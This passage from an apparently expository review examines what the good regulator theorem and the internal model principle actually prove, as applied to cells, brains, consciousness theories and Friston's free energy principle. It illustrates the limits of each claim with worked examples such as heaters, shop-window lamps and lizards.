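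They consider it a strong requirement that the controller run on its own, because noise breaks it. If gusts keep changing the room's temperature, the controller has to keep reacting to hold it within an acceptable range. They find the one-to-one requirement hard to justify at all. It holds for the room with one heater, where a draught of 6 degrees always ends with u = 6. With two heaters, each with its own integrator, the outputs must add up to 6, but the split between them depends on what happened earlier. The room is just as warm, but the draught no longer determines the controller's state. Yeast could be like this too, since Muzzey and colleagues could not rule out several integrators working in parallel.

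Without the one-to-one requirement, Baltieri and colleagues still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. A model, in their sense, is a map from this whole system onto the controller that preserves the dynamics but may merge states. The map is part of an outside observer's description, so it need not correspond to any mechanism in the controller.

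They then show that such a model can always be read as a simple form of Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner keeps updating beliefs about a changing hidden state. Each controller state stands for a belief, which is a set of possible states of the world with no probabilities attached. In the room with one heater, u = 6 would stand for the belief that the draught is 6 degrees. This reasoner predicts how the hidden state will change, but no observation ever alters its prediction. In the example, all the evidence about the draught arrived while the room was cold, and the theorem covers only what happens afterwards. The theorem therefore does not show that cells weigh evidence.

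### How far the principle reaches

Like the 1970 theorem, the principle requires perfection. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a living cell. If the room's integrator leaks 1% of its value every hour, it behaves in the long run like a proportional controller with k = 25 and leaves the room 0.23 degrees too cold. The principle then no longer applies, even though few people would notice the difference in temperature.

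Constant signals are also an unusually easy case. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, point out that the law for a constant contains no number for the controller to get wrong, whereas the law for a regular cycle contains a frequency that the internal copy must match exactly. They consider such an exact match unrealistic in practice. Sontag suggested that the principle might apply to circadian clocks, the daily rhythms inside cells, with the clock acting as a model of day and night. Without correction, a clock with a period of 24.5 hours would be 12 hours off after 24 cycles. Real clocks avoid this by resetting to light, so they don't run on their own as the principle requires.

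| Claim about a cell | Internal model principle | 1970 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, perfect adaptation to constant stimuli requires an integrator | supports it | does not support it |
| A cell that adapts perfectly to steps but not to ramps has one integrator in series | supports it, with the same theory of feedback | does not support it |
| A cell that adapts almost perfectly must contain a model | does not support it | does not support it |
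| A cell contains a general picture of its surroundings | does not support it | does not support it |
| If a cell senses the whole relevant state, some optimal response is a fixed function of that state | does not address it | supports it |

Some cells may have richer models than an integrator. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, simulated a metabolism under fluctuating conditions. They found that a small extension of a common form of regulation, in which a product inhibits its own production, is enough to learn statistical features of the fluctuations. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model of the environment. The simulation shows that a simple cell could have such a model, but neither theorem requires it to, so biologists would have to look for the mechanism in a particular cell to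 find out whether it does.

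## Neuroscience and theories of consciousness

Conant and Ashby hoped that their theorem would lead to a "theoretical neurology", a standard for judging what brains do. They ended their paper by stating that the brain must model its environment. Later writers on the brain have mostly used the theorem as a premise. They note that the brain keeps the body alive, cite the theorem to show that the brain must therefore have a model, and then turn to their main subject, such as emotion, conscience or consciousness.

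### Seth's predictive brain

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), uses the theorem to explain why brains make predictions. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts the signals, compares them with the ones that arrive, and uses the errors to improve its guess. People usually trace this idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who treated perception as a kind of inference. Seth traces it to Ashby because Helmholtz said little about action.

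Ashby used the term *essential variables* for quantities, such as blood sugar and blood pressure, that must stay within limits for an animal to live. Seth argues that the purpose of cognition is to keep them there. The law of requisite variety requires a controller with enough different responses to do this. He adds that, by the good regulator theorem, the controller "must instantiate a model" of what it controls, which for a brain includes both the body and its surroundings. On this view, the brain perceives the world in order to regulate the body.

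Most work on predictive processing concerns vision, but Seth concludes from this that the theory should apply more naturally to *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal condition. He thinks so because an unexpected blood sugar level is more likely to be harmful than an unexpected sight. When blood sugar falls, the body's signals no longer match the brain's prediction, and the person feels hungry. The brain can then make the body burn fat or prompt the person to look for food. Seth proposes that emotions are the brain's best guesses about the causes of such internal signals. In a Nautilus article for general readers, under the heading "Good Regulations", he called keeping essential variables in place "the primary reason for having a brain".

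Seth is more careful with the theorem than many who cite it. He writes that Conant and Ashby were "attempting" a formal proof, and he accepts that a controller can satisfy the theorem with only an implicit model. His example is the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a shaft that carries two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam supply. He counts the governor as an implicit model because the balls' distance from the shaft corresponds to conditions that affect the engine.

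That correspondence exists only because the governor regulates imperfectly. A heavier load needs more steam, but the valve opens further only when the balls hang lower, which happens only when the engine slows. If the speed never varied, the balls would stay at one height and nobody could infer the load from them.

If a model can be as implicit as this, Seth's use of the theorem, once narrowed, matches the proof. But predictive processing requires an explicit model, one that generates predictions, and Seth argues for this kind of model separately. A signal often has several possible causes, and a cause can produce several signals. A racing heart may come from climbing stairs, fear or a fever, and each calls for a different response. In such cases, he writes, "it will pay" to work out the most probable cause.

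Seth's argument for an explicit model is sensible as a claim about what is useful, but the theorem does not support it. The 1970 proof assumes that the regulator can respond to the full state of the system, while predictive processing assumes that the brain has no direct access to the causes of its signals. The theorem therefore does not apply to the cases in which Seth wants an explicit model. Harwood's extension allows for a partial view of the system but, like the original theorem, describes only behaviour.

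Seth also suggests that the 1970 paper goes beyond Ashby's homeostat by implying that a controller with a model can do better than one that searches at random among its settings. The proof doesn't imply this, because it compares finished regulators and doesn't consider how they were found. Seth gives a better reason for using a model in *Inference to the Best Prediction*, his reply to a commentary by the philosopher Wanja Wiese. He argues that the world and the body are so complex that an animal needs a flexible and open-ended way of responding to them.

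The claim that brains use internal models needs experimental evidence of the kind the rubber hand illusion provides. In this illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the person begins to feel that the rubber hand is their own. According to Seth, the matching sight and touch outweigh the sense of where the real arm is, which changes the brain's estimate of which signals come from its own body. However, Seth judged in 2015 that experiments gave "only circumstantial support" even to the basics of predictive processing.

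### Being a model and having one

Three years later, Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, extended this account to the self. They argue that people's experience of being a self comes from the brain's inferences about the body it regulates. They also distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. According to Virgo and colleagues, a system has a model if its states encode priors, which are its expectations about a hidden quantity before its next observation. A regulator that satisfies the 1970 theorem need only be a model, in the sense that some mapping connects the regulated system's states to the regulator's.

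Suppose a shopkeeper wants to keep the light in a window at 500 lux (a unit of brightness) and buys a lamp that measures the daylight with a sensor and makes up the difference. When daylight provides 400 lux, the lamp adds 100. The lamp's output is a one-to-one function of the daylight, so the lamp is a model of the daylight even by the strict standard of isomorphism in Conant and Ashby's abstract.

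A second lamp does the same but also stores the average daylight for each hour of the day, and uses this average if its sensor stops working. While both sensors work, the two lamps behave identically, so they are the same regulator under the theorem. They differ when someone tapes over the sensors, because the first lamp then responds as if it were dark.

| Conditions at noon | Total light with the first lamp, lux | Total light with the second lamp, lux |
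|---|---|---|
| Sensors working | 500 | 500 |
| Sensors covered, usual daylight of 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Sensors covered, storm with daylight of 150 | 650 | 250 |

The second lamp has a model because its stored figure of 400 is an estimate of daylight that it cannot currently measure. That estimate can be wrong. In the storm, the second lamp leaves the window 250 lux too dark, while the lamp without a model leaves it only 150 lux too bright.

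The theorem can show at most that the brain is a model, but Seth and Tsakiris need the brain to have one, since a brain that infers the state of its body must represent that state in some way. The distinction between having a model and being one is harder to maintain if an outside observer may attribute the expectations. Virgo and colleagues allow an observer to attribute a belief, if only a trivial one, to any good regulator, and they concede that one could therefore describe their own models as cases of "being". To keep the distinction, one has to look for something inside the system that plays the role of the stored average.

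### Conscience and the fear of punishment

Frith and Metzinger (2016), in *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, apply the theorem to social life. They assume that conscious experience helps to improve some kinds of human behaviour, and they give a central role to regret, through which a group's norms influence a person's choices. They take the theorem to imply that people who want to avoid punishment must internalise a model of society's preferences, which then begins to regulate them.

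In the theorem's terms, S is what other people will tolerate at a given moment, R is what the person does, and Z is whether the person is punished. For example, three trumpet owners move to a village where the neighbours scold anyone who makes a noise on a Sunday. The first never plays. The second plays only while the neighbours are making a noise themselves. The third works out the rule and plays on the other six days.

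Nobody scolds any of them, so all three are optimal regulators, but only the third has internalised the village's preferences. The first resembles regulator A in the worked example, which takes the same action in every state, and the second relies on the neighbours to know the rule. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people who avoid punishment must internalise a model.

The third newcomer does have advantages, such as playing more often than the first and not needing anyone to copy. These are good reasons to expect people to learn the norms of their group, and psychologists can check whether they do. If Frith and Metzinger need only the claim that people usually internalise norms, they could start from that fact and leave out the theorem. If they mean that people have no alternative, they need the internal-model claim, which the theorem does not support.

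The theorem also does not support the last step, in which the model starts to regulate the person. The mapping in the proof runs from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and a mapping does not control anything. Someone could know exactly what the village dislikes and feel no regret about annoying it. Explaining why knowledge of a norm leads to a guilty conscience requires a theory of regret, which is the more original part of Frith and Metzinger's chapter.

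### From regulation to consciousness

Some writers build a theory of consciousness on the theorem. In *TEVSER*, Igor Pivovarov describes twelve levels of self-representation, from a set of separate regulators to abstract thought. An inner world of felt signals appears at the third level and self-consciousness at the eleventh. Pivovarov insists that these representations exist inside the organism rather than in an observer's description of it, a claim the 1970 proof cannot establish.

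Pivovarov explains how one level leads to the next without relying on the theorem, arguing that separate regulators interfere with one another, so organisms that link them survive better. At the lowest levels, Pivovarov uses "self-representation" to mean only an implicit organisation without any experience. The theorem is hardly needed for self-representation in this weak sense, and the richer representations higher in the hierarchy need some other support.

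Ruffini's theory of consciousness centres on *algorithmic agents*, systems that keep themselves going by using compact models of their world, a goal and a planner. To find out which real systems are such agents, Ruffini set out to prove the theorem mentioned earlier, which measures success by the length of computer programs.

In the set-up, the world W and the regulator R are two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Someone records an outcome, such as the temperature of a room, as a string of bits x. Its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. The same world then runs again with the regulator's output set to zero. The gap

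Δ = K(outcome with the regulator off) − K(outcome with it on)

measures how much simpler the regulator has made the outcome, and R counts as good if Δ is positive.

Ruffini defines a model by shared information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

M is the number of bits saved by describing the world (W) and the regulator (R) together instead of separately. If M exceeds zero by more than a small technical margin, R contains a model of W in Ruffini's sense.

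To prove the main theorem, Ruffini gives each program a starting probability that halves with every additional bit of length. Once the regulated outcome x is known, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator satisfies

P((W, R) given x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. So if the gap is large and a pair shares little information, that pair must be very improbable. Ruffini concludes that successful regulators very probably share a lot of information with their worlds.

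The theorem assumes that both programs are deterministic, that nothing else acts on them, and that each is the shortest program for what it does. It is otherwise much more general than earlier results. It doesn't require a linear world or perfect regulation, and it needs no probabilities for the disturbances, so it can apply to a single run.

The bound is correct, but Ruffini's conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a siren stores 1,000 random bits and plays them as noise unless its mute button is held down, and the regulator is a 20-bit program that holds down the button. With the regulator off, the outcome has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. With it on, the siren is silent, so Δ is nearly 1,000. The regulator cannot share more information with the siren than it contains, so M is at most about 20, and the bound on this pair's probability is roughly 2^(−980).

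That is not strong evidence against such a simple regulator, because a more complex one can be just as unlikely. A second regulator could hold down the button and also store a useless copy of the siren's 1,000 bits. M would then be about 1,000, and the bound would rule out nothing. But a program for either pair has to include the siren's 1,000 bits, so both pairs have a probability of roughly 2^(−1000).

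Ruffini also gives a sharper bound with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), but drops the factor to keep the formula simple. With the factor restored, sharing more information only offsets the penalty for a longer regulator.

Ruffini adds a practical way to measure regulation. K cannot be computed exactly, but a researcher can record the outcome with the regulator on and off, compress both records with a program such as gzip, and compare their sizes. The comparison would detect regulation by a simple thermostat that makes a room warm and cool in a regular cycle, even though the temperature never settles. It would not show that the thermostat contains a model.

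The paper's last claims, about goals and planners, are weaker than they sound. Ruffini grants that any deterministic regulator has a "planner" in the required sense, because it has some rule for turning past signals into actions. Similarly, the regulator only has to behave *as if* it had a goal. Yet Ruffini ends by saying one can reasonably infer that a successful regulator "uses a model". The program that holds down the mute button would probably qualify as an agent by this standard, so the test is far too broad for a theory of consciousness.

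### A premise that both sides accept

Defenders of machine consciousness use the theorem to infer that a system has an internal model, then infer from the model that the system has experience. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto reject only the second step. They believe consciousness depends on metabolism, through which a living thing keeps producing and repairing itself and so has something at stake.

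They accept the first step, the need for internal models, which they say their "paper grants entirely". This internal-model claim goes well beyond the 1970 proof. They add that the theorem leaves open whether the model is the active, forward-looking kind they consider essential to real agency. The first lamp in the shop window shows that the theorem also leaves open whether there is any internal model at all.

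Bishop and Nasuto's own argument about computation should have made them suspicious. They describe an electronic gate that puts out 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if an observer takes 5 volts to mean "true", but OR if the observer takes 0 volts to mean "true". They conclude that what a device computes depends partly on how someone interprets it. One could say the same of a thermostat's "model of room temperature", which may be only an engineer's way of describing a switch.

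Perhaps neither side has much reason to check the proof. Defenders of machine consciousness need the premise, and critics can accept it without weakening their case. So both sides can accept a claim that no one has shown to be true.

### Agents with no evident model

The evidence against the internal-model claim comes largely from artificial life and from dynamical cognitive science, which studies the brain, body and environment as one changing system. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of very simple machines. One has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor on each rear wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. If there is a lamp to the right, the left wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns right until it is heading for the lamp. It keeps correcting its course this way with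 only two wires between its sensors and its wheels.

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist unconnected with the viable system model, studied more capable agents. In work published in 2003, he used simulated evolution to produce a small neural network that moves a body from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. He explained its success by analysing how the network, the body and the falling object affect one another.

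A body's mechanics can also produce behaviour that an observer might attribute to a model. Bishop and Nasuto report the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's example of a walking ant. Much of the ant's coordination comes from the mechanics of its legs and their contact with the ground, although its gait seems to require an elaborate controller. Seth notes that many people see such examples as the main lesson of cybernetics, and quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model".

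These agents bear on the five claims in different ways.

| Claim | Do the agents refute it? |
|---|---|
| Function claim | No. The speed of the vehicle's wheels is a function of the light on its sensors. |
| Title claim | Only if "model" means more than a function. |
| Internal-model claim | Yes. The vehicle steers well, and nothing inside it represents the lamp's position beyond the signals of the moment. |
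| Model-building claim | Yes. Simulated evolution produced Beer's agent without first building a model, unless any successful process counts as building one. |
| Quality claim | Yes, if having no model counts as having a very poor one. |

Braitenberg's vehicle is a clearer counterexample to the internal-model claim than Beer's network, which has changing internal states, some of which might still turn out to represent the falling object. One could call the current in the vehicle's two wires a representation of the light, but then every sensor would contain a model and the claim would be trivial.

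The counterexamples refute the claim that *every* good regulator has an internal model, but they do not show that brains lack one. If the lamp passes behind a wall, the vehicle's sensors detect no light and it stops, whereas an animal may walk round to the other side. Roboticists have also built machines with explicit models. Seth describes one by Bongard and colleagues that keeps several competing models of its own body and chooses the movement that will best show which is right.

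An animal's success often doesn't show which kind of regulator it is. In 1943, Norbert Wiener and two colleagues observed that a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Bishop and Nasuto treat this as an early example of anticipation. But if the mouse runs straight at a steady speed, the cat can also intercept it by closing in while keeping it at a constant angle, without predicting where it will go. A better test is to remove the signal, as with the covered sensors in the shop window. If the mouse runs behind a sofa and the cat goes to wait at the far end, the cat must be using something other than its present view of the mouse.

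## The free energy principle

Friston's free energy principle leads to the claim that an observer can interpret the inside of anything that lasts, whether a cat or a single cell, as holding beliefs about what lies outside. This is far broader than the claim that a cat waiting at the far end of a sofa for a hidden mouse must have something in its head that stands for the mouse. Friston began with a theory of the brain in the 2000s and later recast it as physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) introduces the result, half in jest, as a theory of every "thing". *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of papers a year on the principle roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017 and again by 2020.

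### Surprise and its upper bound

Most physical systems drift towards disorder, but living things keep to a fairly small set of states in which they can survive. *Learned uncertainty*, a paper on anxiety, begins its primer on the free energy principle with this fact. For instance, a lizard's body spends far more time near its working temperature than a few degrees above freezing.

Let p(b) be the long-run probability of finding the lizard in state b. The *surprise* of that state is

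−log₂ p(b).

"Surprise" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the lizard feels anything. If the lizard's skin is warm 80% of the time and cool 20% of the time, being warm has a surprise of 0.32 bits and being cool has a surprise of 2.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each state occurs, is 0.72 bits. This average is Shannon's entropy, the same measure that Conant and Ashby used for outcomes. A lizard that was warm only half the time would have an average surprise of 1 bit. So keeping to a few characteristic states is roughly the same as keeping average surprise low.

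To work out the surprise of a sensation, an animal would need to know how everything outside it produces such sensations. Friston therefore uses a quantity from statistics, *variational free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise. Let η be the state of the outside world, such as whether the lizard is in sun or shade. Let q(η) be a set of probabilities for η, which Friston calls a belief, and let p(η|b) be the correct probabilities given the state of the skin. Then

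F = −log₂ p(b) + D, where D = Σ q(η) log₂[q(η)/p(η|b)].

D measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Suppose a lizard with warm skin is in the sun 75% of the time, and a lizard with cool skin is in the sun 25% of the time.

| Skin | Believed probability of being in the sun | Surprise, bits | D, bits | Free energy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
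| warm | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| warm | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| warm | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| cool | 0.25 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

Free energy can fall in two ways. A warm lizard with a poor belief can improve the belief, which reduces D. A cool lizard whose belief is already correct can only move somewhere warmer, which reduces the surprise itself. Friston calls behaviour that combines the two *active inference*.

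These quantities do not on their own distinguish a healthy lizard from a dead one. A dead lizard that stayed cool forever would have an average surprise of zero, just as a regulator that reliably produces disaster has an H(Z) of zero. Average surprise can distinguish the two lizards only if the probabilities come from living ones, for which lasting cold is very unlikely. Friston and co-authors then treat the states a system usually occupies as the ones it prefers.

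### Inside, outside and the boundary

The principle also needs a way to separate the lizard from its surroundings. Friston divides the world into external states η, internal states μ and a boundary b between them, which he calls a *Markov blanket*. The boundary consists of sensory states and active states. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes a loop in which external states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, which influence active states, which in turn influence external states. For the lizard, the sensory states might be the temperatures of its skin, the active states the tension in its muscles, and the internal states the activity of its nerves.

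The definition itself concerns information. A boundary is a Markov blanket if

p(η, μ|b) = p(η|b) p(μ|b).

Once an observer knows the state of the lizard's skin and muscles, learning the state of its nerves reveals nothing more about the rock it is sitting on.

Even so, the nerves and the rock may be related, because both are related to the skin. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, work out this relation for systems in a steady state, meaning that the overall probabilities stay the same while the individual states keep changing. They mostly consider states with a normal (bell-curve) distribution. For each boundary state b there is an average external state, η(b), and an average internal state, μ(b). The *synchronisation map* σ takes one to the other:

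σ(μ(b)) = η(b).

One of their examples has a single variable of each kind, and its signs and units are changed here to suit the lizard. When the skin is 2 °C warmer than usual, the rock is on average 1 °C warmer than usual and a certain nerve fires 10 more impulses a second. When the skin is 4 °C warmer, the rock is on average 2 °C warmer and the nerve fires 20 more impulses a second. The synchronisation map therefore divides the extra impulses by ten to get the extra warmth of the rock.

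Da Costa and colleagues then attach a belief to each internal state. If the nerve fires 10 extra impulses a second, the belief is a bell curve for the rock's temperature, centred 1 °C above usual. At the average firing rate for a given skin temperature, this belief exactly matches the correct probabilities, so D is zero and free energy is as low as it can be for that state of the skin. Internal states "infer" external ones in this sense, though Da Costa and colleagues write only that the states *look as if* they perform inference.

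They extend the argument to action. In their simulations, they start a system in an improbable sensory state and watch it settle. The active states rise as the sensory states fall, and vice versa, much as a controller's output opposes an error. They compare this behavior with the feedback controllers engineers use most. On average, free energy mostly falls as the system settles, though it can rise briefly. The fall is not very surprising, because low free energy goes with the states the system occupies most often, and a system disturbed from its steady state tends to return to them.

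### What Friston and his co-authors cite the theorem for

An author writing about the free energy principle could use the good regulator theorem as a premise, as an independent result that supports a similar conclusion, or as a corollary of the principle.

*The Markov blankets of life*, a 2018 article by Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues, treats the good regulator theorem as a parallel to its own argument. They start from the fact that free energy, averaged over time, cannot be lower than entropy. They conclude that any system that keeps its entropy low by reducing uncertainty about the causes of its sensations "must have a model" of the regularities it expects to meet. Over its lifetime and its species' evolution, the organism then "will become a model of its environment", which they call "entirely consistent with" the theorem.

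The argument doesn't depend on the citation, but the citation may mislead readers about how much the theorem establishes. The passage moves from *having* a model to *becoming* one, and the 1970 proof supports at most a weak form of being one. Kirchhoff and colleagues go on to suggest that organisms are close to optimal models of their local surroundings, but Conant and Ashby proved nothing about how good a model is.

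In the 2019 monograph, Friston presents the theorem as something close to a corollary. He introduces the part on inference by asking how "notions like the good regulator theorem" and the Bayesian brain hypothesis (the idea that the brain works by probabilistic inference) "could be substantiated in terms of a sentient physics". A proved theorem doesn't need substantiating, so he presumably means the broader idea in its title. His answer is that internal states encode probabilistic beliefs about external states, which is the internal-model claim. He argues for it from the Markov blanket and the steady state without using Conant and Ashby's proof, so this is another citation that the argument doesn't depend on.

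Da Costa and colleagues' 2021 article does not cite Conant and Ashby among its 120 references. Virgo and colleagues nonetheless name it, along with Friston's monograph, as work in which one can still feel the influence of the 1970 paper's title. They may be right, since the article builds on the monograph, but this kind of influence does not mean that the article uses the theorem in a proof.

Work on the free energy principle sometimes uses Ashby's law of requisite variety instead of the good regulator theorem. *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception*, which Friston co-wrote, describes a tiny demon in the doorway of an open fridge, swatting away particles of warm air. If the demon can swat only a few particles at a time, it only delays the warming. To keep the fridge cold, it needs enough responses for all the particles, as Ashby's law requires. The example explains how a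 system can keep its entropy low, and it does so without mentioning a model.

None of these works uses the theorem as a premise, so a flaw in the 1970 proof would not refute the free energy principle. The theorem is also not independent evidence for internal beliefs, because Conant and Ashby did not prove that regulators have any.

### Two functions that run in opposite directions

The theorem and the synchronisation map both start from low entropy. If Z is the lizard's skin temperature, then the entropy H(Z) is the lizard's average surprise about that temperature. Neither uses a separate list of good outcomes in its mathematics.

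Conant and Ashby's mapping h takes a state of the system to an action of the regulator, whereas the synchronisation map σ takes an average internal state to an average external state. σ does not output an action because actions are part of the boundary in Friston's scheme.

| | 1970 theorem | Synchronisation map |
|---|---|---|
| Takes | the system's state | the average internal state for a given boundary state |
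| Gives | the regulator's action | the average external state for the same boundary state |
| Access to the outside | complete | only through the boundary |
| Must regulation be optimal? | yes | no |
| Randomness | none in the simplest optimal regulator | allowed, because the map relates averages |
| Time | a single draw from fixed probabilities | a process that continues in a steady state |

The direction matters because a function can give several inputs the same output but cannot give one input several outputs. In the 1970 theorem, the regulator can therefore take the same action in every state of the world, as regulator A does in the worked example. The synchronisation map does not allow the corresponding case, in which the lizard's nerve would fire at the same average rate whatever the temperature of its skin. The average temperature of the rock would still differ between warm skin and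 cool skin, and no function can turn one firing rate into two temperatures.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the map exists exactly when any two boundary states that give the same average internal state also give the same average external state. Intuitively, they explain, the inside needs enough capacity to represent the outside. If the inside has at least as many dimensions as the boundary and the connection strengths are picked at random, the condition holds with probability 1. It can fail when the inside compresses sensory input. For example, if a lizard had a warmth sensor on each side of its body but kept only the total of the two readings, it could not represent which side the sun was on.

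Friston's monograph argues more briefly that the map must exist because every boundary state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state. This shows only that each boundary state pairs an internal state with an external one. The nerve with a constant firing rate also has one most likely internal state for each boundary state, but it is the same state every time. Elsewhere in the monograph, Friston assumes that there are more internal states than boundary states. This would usually prevent the problem, but the nerve shows that having more internal states is not always enough.

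The synchronisation map is thus closer than the 1970 theorem to what people ordinarily mean by an internal model, but it is much less closely connected to regulation. Conant and Ashby derive their function from the fact that the regulator is optimal, whereas Da Costa and colleagues derive theirs from correlations, which can be just as strong in a system that regulates badly. If the temperatures of the rock and the skin and the firing rate of the nerve all varied ten times as widely, the entropy of each would rise by about 3.3 bits, and the lizard might well die. The map would still divide the extra impulses by ten. Low entropy therefore motivates the principle, but it does not make internal states match external ones.

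### Whether internal states hold the beliefs

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) wrote the most detailed early criticism, *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They found errors in several steps of the version that Friston published in 2013.

One error concerned the boundary. Friston had described it in terms of influence: the inside and outside affect each other only through the senses and actions. Later papers described it in terms of information, as in the definition above. Biehl and colleagues gave examples of systems that satisfy either description without satisfying the other. The descriptions can differ because influences run in loops. The rock warms the skin, the skin affects the nerves, the nerves move the muscles, and the muscles carry the lizard to another rock. The nerves and the rock can then be correlated in a way that the present state of the skin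 and muscles does not account for.

Biehl and colleagues also disproved the central lemma of the 2013 paper as stated. According to the lemma, one can always rewrite the system's motion using the free energy of a belief that depends only on internal states. They found systems for which no such belief exists, and others for which one exists but can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. In either case, the internal states do not encode the solution to an inference problem.

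Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that of these observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They said that the principle applies only where both descriptions of the boundary hold, because the blanket arises from a sparse pattern of influences. They admitted that much of the critique was understandable because earlier papers had not made this explicit. They found it unremarkable that a belief can be far from the correct probabilities, since this is the difference between approximate and exact inference. This is a fair defence of the later theory, but it means that the 2013 argument did not cover every system it seemed to.

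Biehl and colleagues had already noted that the newer versions escape their counterexamples, because the belief there depends on the most likely internal state for a given boundary state, not on the internal state that actually occurs. But the boundary state alone determines this most likely state, so they doubted that the internal states, rather than the senses and muscles, can be said to encode the belief. The 2025 review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* still presents the map in this form.

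In the three-variable lizard example, the skin's temperature accounts for a third of the variation in the rock's temperature, while the nerve's actual firing rate accounts for only a ninth. Someone could therefore estimate the rock's temperature more accurately by measuring the skin than by measuring the nerve.

By the definition of a Markov blanket, internal states add no information about external states beyond what the blanket already provides. This is hard to reconcile with memory. When the mouse is behind the sofa, the cat's eyes carry no information about where it is, but the cat's brain must, because the cat goes to the far end. An observer who knew the present state of the cat's senses and muscles could therefore still learn something about the mouse from the cat's brain, unless the cat's posture already revealed it all. So the clearest evidence that an animal has an internal model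 is also evidence that its present senses and muscles are not a Markov blanket. Da Costa and colleagues suggest enlarging the sensory states to include their rates of change, which would take in the recent past, but a mouse that disappeared a minute ago seems harder to accommodate.

### Whether the principle describes real behaviour

Aguilera and colleagues tested the newer version on linear systems with random noise and weak connections between the parts, which they thought were the simplest systems that could display the necessary behaviour. They found that the synchronisation map exists in many of these systems. Contrary to what the literature often suggests, the map doesn't depend on having a Markov blanket, because any set of variables with suitable correlations can connect the inside to the outside in this way.

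The other requirements proved much more restrictive. The principle needs a true Markov blanket, and certain circulating flows must not cross between the parts of the system. Aguilera and colleagues found that both conditions hold only for a narrow range of connections, mainly those in which each part affects its neighbour exactly as the neighbour affects it. They doubt that living things are like this, since a lizard's behaviour, for example, depends heavily on the sun, which the lizard does not affect.

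Their main objection is that Friston's derivation uses the average rate of change for a given boundary state, which leaves out how the system got there. Suppose a lizard's skin is at 30 °C. The lizard may have just left the shade and be warming up, or it may have just left the sun and be cooling down. Averaged over many such moments, the rate of change might be close to zero, even though the temperature is rising or falling each time. Aguilera and colleagues simulated small systems and compared the most likely external state with a variable that followed this average rate. The two diverged even when there was very little noise. With weak connections, they agreed only if there was no noise and the agent sensed its surroundings without affecting them.

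By then, Friston and colleagues had adopted the more modest position that the interpretation as inference "emerges only in expectation". Aguilera and colleagues answer with an analogy from evolution. Even if a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, we can infer little from this about what one animal will do next, which depends on its own history.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state changes over time. But they argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the relation between surprise and free energy, particularly where each reaches its minimum. They credit the exchange with improving understanding of what the principle covers. Some of the mathematics remains in dispute, but the reply doesn't restore the simple view that any bounded system's internal states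 track the outside from moment to moment.

These criticisms do not apply to every use of free energy. Many researchers assume from the start that the animal or robot they are modelling minimises free energy, and Biehl and colleagues say explicitly that their objections do not affect such models. Ruffini describes active inference as modelling agents that minimise free energy under a *generative model*, a set of probabilities for how the world produces sensations. *A tale of two densities* argues that an organism uses its generative model as a control system, choosing actions that keep it within the limits of its kind. Such work may predict behaviour well, which would be good evidence that the animal has a model. But it can't show that every good regulator has one, because the researchers assume the model from the start.

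Da Costa and colleagues propose a more direct test: record an organism's internal activity, its surroundings, and its senses and muscles over time, then check whether the boundary is a Markov blanket and whether the synchronisation map exists. They say that accounting for such data remains a challenge.

### Beliefs without free energy

Virgo and colleagues developed their own good regulator theorem partly to understand the central argument of Friston's monograph without its approximations and technical assumptions. Their version needs only an agent, an environment, and a set G of acceptable combinations of the two. It does not involve entropy, noise or a steady state.

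As before, a good regulator needs a non-empty set R within G that the pair never leaves once inside. The belief that an observer can assign to the agent's state x is then the set of environment states y that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

In one example, a lizard alternates between two states, out and in, every twelve hours, and its environment alternates between day and night. The lizard has no senses and runs on a clock. The only unacceptable combination is being out at night. If the lizard is out by day and in at night, that pattern continues forever, so R contains these two combinations. By the formula, a lizard that is out believes it is day, and a lizard that is in believes it is night. Both beliefs are true, and the lizard's belief changes whenever day changes to night or night to day.

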